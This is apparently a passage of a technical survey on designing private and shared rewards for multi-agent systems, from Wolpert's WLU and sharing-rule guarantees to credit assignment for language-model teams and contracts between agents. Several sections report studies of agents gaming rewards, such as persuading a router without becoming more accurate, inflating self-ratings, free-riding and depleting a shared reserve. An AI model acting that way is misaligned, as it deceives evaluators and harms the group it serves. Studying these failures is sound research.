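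The WLU meets all three conditions but guarantees no more than half of the best possible global value. If site b is worth 0.99 and site c is worth 0.01, agents using the WLU can get stuck at a global value of 1.01 when 1.99 was possible. A team game has the same equilibria and so the same guarantee.

Gairing looked for the sharing rule with the highest guarantee. The simplest case has at most two agents at any site, so the only choice is the fraction $s$ that each receives when two share a site. For this case, the formulas in *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) give a price of anarchy equal to the smaller of $1/(2-s)$ and $1/(1+s)$, and a price of stability of $1/(1+s)$.

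| Share for each of two visitors | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (WLU) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 (equal sharing) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 (full value for both) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If $s$ is too low, agents won't join a site to push out a visitor that has a good alternative. If $s$ is too high, they crowd together and leave other sites empty. The two risks balance at $s = 1/2$, so equal sharing has the best worst case when at most two agents can meet.

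With more agents, crowding becomes a bigger problem, and the guarantee for equal sharing falls towards one half. Gairing's best rule gives each agent at a crowded site less than an equal share, about 0.42 of the value for each of two agents, 0.25 for each of three and 0.18 for each of four. This rule guarantees $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best total. Gairing proved that no other sharing rule can guarantee more for every number of agents. When all agents have the same list of options, no fast central algorithm can guarantee more either, unless P = NP.

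Raising the guarantee at the worst equilibrium lowers the guarantee at the best one, and Ramaswamy and colleagues worked out the exact tradeoff. Any rule that guarantees 63% at the worst equilibrium guarantees only 63% at the best, so in some games agents won't stay at the best arrangement even if they start there. A rule that always makes the best arrangement an equilibrium can guarantee at most 50% at the worst equilibrium. Among rules whose shares never rise with crowding, only the WLU always makes the best arrangement an equilibrium.

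Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a way to get both guarantees, but the agents need more information. Each agent finds the best empty site on its own list. It also finds the best empty site when the search includes the lists of agents that could make room for it through a chain of moves. If the second site is worth more, the agent uses Gairing's rule. Otherwise it uses the WLU.

In the site example, agent 2 at c can't reach a better empty site, but agent 1 could go to b, worth 0.9. Agent 2 therefore uses Gairing's rule and joins a. Agent 1 then finds that b is the best empty site on either list, switches to the WLU and moves there. In the example where each agent has its own site worth 0.4, neither agent could free up anything better for the other, so both use the WLU and avoid crowding.

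### Other kinds of objective

*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) extended the search for good sharing rules beyond covering games. It allows the value of a resource to depend in any way on how many agents use it, as long as $G$ is a sum over resources. Solving a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem, then gives the sharing rule with the best worst case. For $n$ agents, the programme has only $n + 1$ unknowns, however many options each agent has.

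Private utilities that don't reproduce the global objective can give better guarantees than a team game. The size of the advantage depends on the curvature $C$, which measures how quickly returns diminish. It is 0 when every extra agent adds as much as the first and 1 when extra agents eventually add nothing. Konda and colleagues give the guarantee as $1/(1 + C)$ for a team game and $1 - C/e$ for the best design.

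| Curvature $C$ | Team game | Best design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Because the WLU leads to the same best responses as a team game, it has the same guarantees. Covering games have a curvature of 1, so the last row applies to them.

These results assume that the designer can assign any utilities at no cost. *Compensation Design* (2026) considers real payments, where the designer has a limited budget and the agents have private costs of taking part. The standard way of sharing value, which amounts to equal sharing in covering games, may then leave no equilibrium in which the agents make definite choices.

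### Limits on time and information

The 63% guarantee applies only once the agents reach an equilibrium, which can take a very long time. Konda and colleagues asked how good the result is after a fixed number of rounds. The agents start with no sites and take turns, each choosing its best response once per round. In covering games, no sharing rule in the class they studied can guarantee more than one half after any fixed number of rounds. The team game and the WLU guarantee one half after a single round.

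Gairing's rule has the best equilibrium guarantee, but it can do much worse early on. Suppose ten agents move in turn, and all can visit a shared site worth 1. Each agent after the first also has a site of its own, worth slightly less than the share it would get by joining the earlier agents at the shared site. Every agent therefore joins the shared site, and $G$ is 1 after the first round. If all but the first had used their own sites, $G$ would have been about 2.4. With more agents the gap grows without limit, so the rule guarantees no fixed fraction of the best possible $G$ after one round. In the second round, agents start to leave the shared site.

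These are worst cases, and typical differences may be small. Konda and colleagues simulated 100 random problems in which 20 agents defended 30 targets, and each agent assigned to a target had an even chance of defending it successfully. The team game, the best one-round design and the best equilibrium design performed similarly on average, and rounds after the second made almost no difference.

Learning agents may also escape some of the equilibria that trap agents playing exact best responses. In the site example under the WLU, suppose that a fraction $q$ of the time, agent 2 explores by trying site a. Agent 1's average utility at a is then $1 - q$, so b becomes better once $q$ exceeds 0.1. Agent 1 then leaves, and agent 2 can settle at a. If b were worth only 0.5, agent 2 would have to visit a more than half the time for agent 1 to leave.

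*Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) proves that if even one agent in a covering game cannot see one other agent's choice, no sharing rule can guarantee more than one half. This holds even if the designer gives different agents different rules. Gairing's rule therefore loses its entire worst-case advantage over the WLU.

The WLU still guarantees one half if, in every pair of agents, at least one can see the other. Each agent computes its WLU from only the agents it can see, so the utility is no longer exactly factored. An agent that cannot see another visitor at its site credits itself with the site's full value even though its real contribution is zero.

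The guarantee gets worse as more links go missing. Suppose ten agents play a covering game and some of them are "blind", meaning they see nobody but the others can see them. The best possible guarantee is one half with one blind agent, a third with two and a quarter with three. Singh and Brown proved that the WLU achieves the best possible guarantee in each case.

The results are quite different when agents are more valuable together, as in the game with A and B. Singh and Brown studied objectives where each extra agent at a resource adds at least as much as the one before. They found that no sharing rule has a better guarantee than one that gives each agent the basic value of the resources it chooses, regardless of what the others do, so agents do not need to see each other. But the guarantee is weak. If $n$ agents together are worth $w(n)$ times as much as one agent alone, it is $n/w(n)$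 of the best total. For ten agents worth 100 times as much as one, that is only 10%.

These results make a good case for unfactored utilities in covering games where every agent can see the others and has time to reach an equilibrium. They make a weaker case for large systems of learning agents, because the theorems leave out the noise in the agents' rewards. In the seven-night bar experiment, for example, equal sharing did far worse than the WLU. However, the guarantees above do not apply to that problem, because overcrowding lowered a night's value and so it was not a covering game.

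### What the world utility leaves out

The designer may also have chosen the wrong $G$. Wolpert takes $G$ as given and does not ask whether it describes what the designer wants. Let $V$ stand for everything the designer values. In the site example, suppose a trip to site b causes wear that the designer would count as a loss of 1 but forgot to include in $G$.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | $G$ | $V$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
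| a | c | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| a | a | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| b | a | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| b | c | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Equal sharing leads the agents to the arrangement with the highest $G$, but that arrangement is now worth 0.9 to the designer, while the one where the WLU agents got stuck is worth 1.1. A method that is better at maximising $G$ can therefore leave the designer worse off.

Another factored utility cannot fix this. When agent 2 is at a, agent 1's switch from a to b raises $G$ by 0.9 but lowers $V$ by 0.1. Any utility that is factored for $G$ must reward that switch, so it is unfactored for $V$. Subtracting a clamped term does not help, because the term does not depend on agent 1's action. Making the utility easier to learn would only lead agent 1 to b sooner.

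Some omissions are harmless. If the wear reduced $V$ by only 0.5, the same switch would raise $V$ by 0.4. When agent 2 is at c, the switch lowers both $G$ and $V$. Agent 2's choices do not affect the wear, so every unilateral change would move $G$ and $V$ in the same direction, and a utility factored for $G$ would also be factored for $V$. An omission matters when an agent can affect the omitted quantity enough to reverse the ranking of two of its moves.

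If the designer includes the full wear of 1 in the world utility, agent 1's WLU for visiting b becomes 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Agent 1 then prefers a even when agent 2 is already there, agent 2 moves to c, and the agents settle on the arrangement worth 1.1. But the designer must learn about the wear from a source other than the agents' rewards, which were computed without it.

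## Private and shared rewards in deep learning and language-model agents

Many agents in Wolpert and Tumer's experiments kept a small table with a reward estimate for each action. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that turns an agent's observations into action probabilities. Policy gradient methods, a common way to train such a network, adjust each action's probability in proportion to the score it earned, but the designer still has to choose how to score actions. Researchers in this field usually call a difference utility a "difference reward" and have built several well-known methods on it.

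### Counterfactual baselines

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, the 2018 conference paper behind COMA, adapted the aristocrat utility to deep learning. COMA works as follows:

1. Each agent chooses an action from its own limited view, and all agents receive the same team reward.
2. A central network, the critic, sees the whole state $s$ and the joint action $a$. It learns to predict $Q(s, a)$, the total team reward still to come.
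3. For each agent, the critic predicts this total for every action the agent could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed.
4. The program averages these predictions, weighted by the agent's current action probabilities $\pi_i$, and subtracts the average from the prediction for the action taken:

$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \sum_b \pi_i(b)\, Q(s, a_{-i}, b).$$

5. The agent makes the action more likely if this score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

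The average in step 4 is the counterfactual baseline. For example, suppose router Y is at B and router X picks A or B with equal probability. $G$ is −7 if X picks A and −8 if X picks B. In the simplest policy, which has one adjustable number, each update moves X towards the action it took by half that action's score.

| X's action | $G$ | COMA score | Push towards A using $G$ | Push towards A using COMA |
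| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −7 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 0.25 |
| B | −8 | −0.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Average | −7.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both signals push X towards A by 0.25 on average, so the baseline does not change X's objective. It changes only the noise in single updates, which range from −3.5 to 4 when based on $G$. This assumes the critic predicts accurately. Errors in the baseline do not bias the updates, since the baseline is the same whichever action X took, but errors in the prediction for the chosen action can push X in the wrong direction.

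The test used small battles in the computer game StarCraft. Each agent controlled one unit and could see only as far as it could shoot. The table gives average win rates in per cent. The middle column shows results for a version that kept a central critic but subtracted a single estimate of how good the state was, without working out each agent's alternatives.

| Battle | COMA | Central critic, no counterfactual baseline | Critics with one agent's view (better of two) |
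| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 56 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 | 63 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 | 57 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 47 | 39 | 27 |

All these agents received the same team reward, so the gains came from a better learning signal, not a different goal. In the hardest battle, though, a simple hand-written rule won 63% of the time.

### Adding up difference rewards over time

COMA's critic predicts total future reward, which depends on how every agent will behave. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, predict only the immediate reward, which is easier to learn. At each step they subtract the average immediate reward over the agent's possible actions from the reward received, and they add up these differences over the rest of the episode. In two grid-world tasks, their method did better than COMA as teams grew. With five or eight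 predators chasing one prey, COMA did worse than agents that learned independently from the team reward.

Castellini and colleagues also offer a proof that their method changes only the noise. The proof treats the subtracted terms as independent of the agent's current action, but the later terms depend on states that this action influences. Suppose an agent can receive a reward of 3 now, or wait and receive 5 at the next step whatever it does then. Let $b$ be the average immediate reward at the first step.

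| First action | $G$ | Difference at step 1 | Difference at step 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take 3 | 3 | $3 - b$ | 0 − 0 = 0 | $3 - b$ |
| Wait | 5 | $0 - b$ | 5 − 5 = 0 | $-b$ |

The sum is higher for taking 3 than for waiting, even though waiting raises $G$ by 2, so the summed reward is unfactored. This happens because the effect set omits the state at step 2. COMA avoids this error by comparing the predicted totals, which are 3 for taking and 5 for waiting.

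Li, Xie and Lu identified this shift in the objective in *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2022). They multiply the term subtracted at the current step by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the term at the next step by $\beta^2$, and so on. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the plain team reward, and $\beta = 1$ gives the summed differences. In the example, waiting scores higher only if $5 - 5\beta^2 > 3$, which requires $\beta$ to be below about 0.63.

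In StarCraft tests on nine maps, $\beta = 1$ was unstable and did poorly throughout. The best value was 0.6 on hard maps and 0.3 on the hardest. In a 16-agent game where actions had no effect on later rewards, higher values of $\beta$ worked better, as the example suggests. The StarCraft results are less clear evidence of a shifted objective, because Li, Xie and Lu attribute most of the trouble to errors in the predicted rewards.

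The plain team reward has also performed better than the early results suggested. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which agents sharing one network learned from the team reward alone. These agents matched counterfactual and value-factorisation methods on the same StarCraft benchmarks. Reducing noise in the reward is therefore not always worth the added complexity.

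### One reward for a team of language models

A language model's action can be a whole message, so no critic can go through every alternative. A common training method, GRPO, instead samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each with the group's average. *s³* (2026) applies this to whole teams. Eight teams attempt each problem independently, and everything that any member of team $k$ writes receives the same score,

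$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \epsilon},$$

where $R_k$ is the team's reward, $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

With the other seven results fixed, a higher $R_k$ always gives a higher score, so the score is factored on any one problem. But dividing by $\sigma_R$ changes how much different problems count. If only one team in eight succeeds, it scores about 2.6, but if four succeed, each scores 1. With large groups, a rise of 4 percentage points in the success rate on the harder problem would outweigh a fall of 5 points on the easier one, even though the average success rate would fall.

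*Avalon-M1* also trains every agent on one collective score, with no individual credit, but describes this as unusual. Some methods train only a planner and keep the other models fixed, while others estimate each agent's contribution. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash adds a collaboration bonus and a delay penalty to the team's reward. Such a reward is factored only if the designer's $G$ weights collaboration and speed in the same proportions.

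*Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) compared joint and individual rewards in a team of language models that plan, write and review text. On 150 writing tasks, replacing the joint reward with individual ones lowered the score for structure and style from 98.7% to 94.0% and raised the number of turns per task from 8.3 to 12.1. The loss in quality is modest, but the extra turns are consistent with each agent improving its own part without counting the work this makes for the others.

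Critics often object that shared rewards encourage free-riding. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, because an agent that contributed nothing is still rewarded when the team succeeds. But unlike the workers in Holmström's theorem, a model whose reward isn't reduced by effort gains nothing by staying idle if its help would raise the team's reward. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) found "lazy" agents in two-role teams but traced them to the formula that GRPO uses over several turns, so their laziness looks more like a learning problem than a conflict of interest.

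### Rewarding each agent's contribution

Li and colleagues train a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and gives the final answer. Under the shared reward, both receive the team's result, $R_{\text{joint}}$. Their alternative, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without help, and rewards the Thinker with

$$r_{\text{Thinker}} = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}.$$

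The Thinker's reward is the WLU with the Thinker clamped to "absent", so it is factored, at least before the training program rescales it. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets 0 when the team is right but the Solver would have been right alone, and −1 when it causes the Solver to change a right answer to a wrong one. The Solver receives a mixture of the team and solo results, because removing the Solver would leave no answer to compare.

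The results below are percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AMC23, a much smaller set.

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

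The MATH500 gains are 5 to 11 extra problems out of 500, and CCPO used more computation. With a different update rule, the shared reward scored higher than CCPO on one model, 87.0 to 84.4. These results are weak evidence that individual credit helps in a team of two.

Li and colleagues also tested SEPO, in which each model scores itself and its partner. The program converts these scores into each model's share of the credit, which determines a bonus between −1 and 1. The reward is 1 plus 0.2 times the bonus if the answer is right, and −1 minus 0.2 times the bonus if it is wrong. A right answer therefore always earns more than a wrong one, since the first earns at least 0.8 and the second at most −0.8. But the reward breaks the condition on ties, because when the answer is right, a model earns more by rating itself higher or its partner lower, although neither changes $G$. If every attempt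 at a problem succeeds, the rewards differ only because of these ratings.

A more serious conflict can arise when models compete to have their answers used. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* studies systems in which several models answer and a router, here a program that selects answers, picks one. Under "winner-take-all", only the chosen model receives the reward. The private utilities add up to $G$, as they did for the selfish drivers. Suppose agent 1 is right 60% of the time and agent 2 is right 90% of the time, and agent 1 learns to write more persuasively without becoming more accurate:

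| Chance that the router picks agent 1 | Agent 1's average reward | Agent 2's average reward | $G$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Agent 1 gains 0.18 while $G$ falls by 0.09, so winner-take-all is unfactored. The paper proves that the error in agent 1's learning signal comes entirely from the reward it takes from its competitors. If the router ignores the content of the answers, agent 1 cannot take reward from its competitors, and the error disappears.

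Like the WLU, a removal reward subtracts what the router would have achieved without agent 1, so it is factored. Winner-take-all finished below the shared reward in all eight small simulated systems. The nine-agent experiment with language models doesn't test this harm, because its router picked at random. In that experiment, the removal reward beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. It was clearly more stable than the shared reward at a high learning rate, where four of ten agents collapsed on the shared reward and none did on the removal reward.

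Estimating the removal term can also add noise. One version of the estimate divided by the router's probability of picking each answer, which became tiny for some answers once the router strongly favored others. Its noise was 1.9 times that of the shared reward early in training and 15 times later.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, keep every agent in place and replace a single message. If everything the agents read is in a written record, a program can return to any point in it, insert another message from the same agent, and rerun the rest of the team. Their method, C3, samples $n$ alternative messages and, with equal numbers of reruns, scores message $j$ by

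$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j} \hat Q_k,$$

where $\hat Q_j$ is the team's average result after message $j$. If one plan leads to a right answer in three of four reruns and another in one of four, their scores are 0.5 and −0.5. The results of the other messages do not depend on message $j$, so the score is $G$ minus an independent term, apart from sampling noise.

Chen and colleagues trained a two-agent team, a Reasoner that plans and an Actor that writes the solution, five times with each method. On MATH500, C3 reached 82.8%. MAGRPO, which gives both agents one score for the whole run, reached 74.5%, and MAPPO, which uses a central critic, reached 69.3%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, C3 and MAGRPO tied at 93.4%. The large gain on MATH500 came under a tight limit on answer length. When they allowed longer answers and trained one model per method, C3 improved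 on the starting model by 2.3 points across four benchmarks, compared with 1.2 for MAPPO.

Credit was harder to assign in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues ranked alternative opening messages separately on each half of the reruns. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 with two agents and 0.01 with ten, because the opening message made almost no difference to the result in the longer chain. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, adds that such reruns take more computation as the record gets longer and the number of messages grows.

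Removing an agent can put the others in an unfamiliar situation. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each describe one region of a medical image, and another combines their text into a report. Rewarding each regional agent by how much the report worsened without its text gave slightly worse clinical scores than the shared reward. The paper's explanation is that this reward also depended on how well the combining agent handled the missing text. That dependence does not change which of a regional agent's messages scores highest when the other agents' messages are fixed, so the reward can be factored and still give a poor learning signal.

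Some methods use the Shapley value, which averages an agent's added value over every order in which the team could assemble. For two agents, with $v(S)$ as the result that group $S$ achieves, agent 1 receives

$$\tfrac12\, v(\{1\}) + \tfrac12\,\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big].$$

The Shapley value is not generally factored, because $v(\{1\})$ depends on agent 1's own action. If a change raises agent 1's solo result by 3 and lowers the team's by 1, its Shapley value rises by 1 while $G$ falls by 1. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* avoids this problem by averaging over what absent agents would normally do instead of deleting them. On average, each agent then learns in the direction that raises $G$.

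*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a Shapley-based reward with a shared reward for accuracy and another for using tools well. The shared part probably limits the conflict, but it does not guarantee that the sum is factored.

### Language-model agents with goals of their own

All the models above learned from a reward. In many other experiments, researchers give an already trained model a goal in its instructions, without training it further to meet that goal. Its behaviour depends on how it interprets the instructions and on its earlier training, so it may not show what would maximise the stated goal.

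*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) told each of four agents to keep its own electricity service running. Each had a surplus by day and a shortage at night, and all drew on a shared reserve that refilled under moderate use. Nobody told them to protect the reserve, and they drew so much from it that they defeated their own aim. Their instructions did not require this overuse, since an agent that cares about its service over the whole run has reason to save power for later.

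An earlier simulation, GovSim, had a similar result with fisheries, pastures and pollution. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in GovSim sustained the resource, mostly because they failed to work out the long-term effects of using it. Agents in a 2025 study did better when they explicitly considered future consequences. So these failures are at least partly due to poor foresight, which a factored utility alone would not fix.

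Public goods games have a clearer conflict of interest. Each of $n$ players puts some money into a pot, and the organiser multiplies the pot by $r$ and divides it equally among them. A player who contributes 1 gets back $r/n$, while the group gains $r - 1$. With three players and $r = 2$, the contributor loses $1/3$ and the group's total payoff rises by 1. Contributing nothing maximises a player's own payoff, but the total is highest when everybody contributes everything.

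*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, become free-riders in these games. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation began at roughly 40–60% and declined over ten rounds in all three models tested. Cooperation fell faster with Vietnamese instructions than with English ones, although the payoffs were the same.

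In contrast to earlier results, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that seven of eleven models contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and only one contributed less. In the same game, simple simulated players that copied human habits of conditional cooperation went from contributing 48% of their money to contributing 7%.

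*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation varied 48-fold across models. The company that made a model explained more of this variation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Reasoning alone is therefore unlikely to cause free-riding. A designer cannot assume that a model will pursue its own payoff, or that it will sacrifice that payoff for the group.

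*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) tested private rewards more directly by training a model on its own payoff in two-player games where individual and joint gain conflict. It concluded that current models and training methods were not ready for such settings. Ordinary single-agent training ignores that the other player is learning too. The paper proposed Advantage Alignment, a method previously used with small networks.

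### Contracts and payments between agents

When agents have separate owners, the designer may be unable to replace their private utilities, but the agents can agree to change their own incentives. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), each agent keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$R_i' = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

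If $s = 1/n$, every agent receives an equal share of the total, as in a team game. Agents can often keep a larger share. When router X joins Y at B, X saves 1 millisecond and Y loses 2, so under the contract X gains $s - 2(1 - s)$, which is negative when $s$ is below 2/3. Checking the other three possible switches shows that both routers' utilities are factored for any $s$ from 1/2 up to, but not including, 2/3.

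Agents can also pay each other for particular actions. Suppose Y promises X the equivalent of 1.5 milliseconds if X uses A.

| | X's cost after payment | Y's cost after payment | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No contract, both at B | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Contract, X at A and Y at B | 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 7 |

Both routers gain half a millisecond, and X now prefers A when Y is at B. Any payment between 1 and 2 would leave both better off. The payment cancels out of the total, as *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) notes for payments to a learning agent. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) proposes using Shapley values to set payments between self-interested language models. If we treat the delay of 4 milliseconds without a contract as what each router can achieve alone, the Shapley value gives the same payment of 1.5.

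*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proves that if agents can make binding contracts of this sort, can see the full state, and have a wide enough range of possible contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the highest total reward. In such an equilibrium, each agent's plan is a best response from every point in the game, including points the agents never reach. The theorem does not show that learning agents will find a good contract, so Christoffersen and colleagues designed a separate training method for that.

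Language models can draw up contracts themselves. In *CoopEval* (2026), each agent proposes a set of payments and the agents vote on which set to adopt. The paper cites a 2005 result that one-sided promises of payment do not secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so later designs require players to accept a contract before it takes effect. The two routers are an easier case because only X has to change its behaviour. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain while moving towards a goal, in a game where cooperation has a downside early and a benefit later. When the models negotiated enforceable contracts, they could achieve better joint outcomes than with ordinary trading.

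But payments can also weaken incentives to cooperate. In *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), language-model agents played a public goods game in which a leader could fine members. When members could offer the leader payments, they contributed less and the group earned less in total. This held for every model and every goal the researchers gave the leader. With one model, free riders who offered a payment received an average fine of 1.8 instead of 7.7 under one type of leader, and 0.4 instead of 2.1 under another. Making dealings with the leader public did not prevent the loss.
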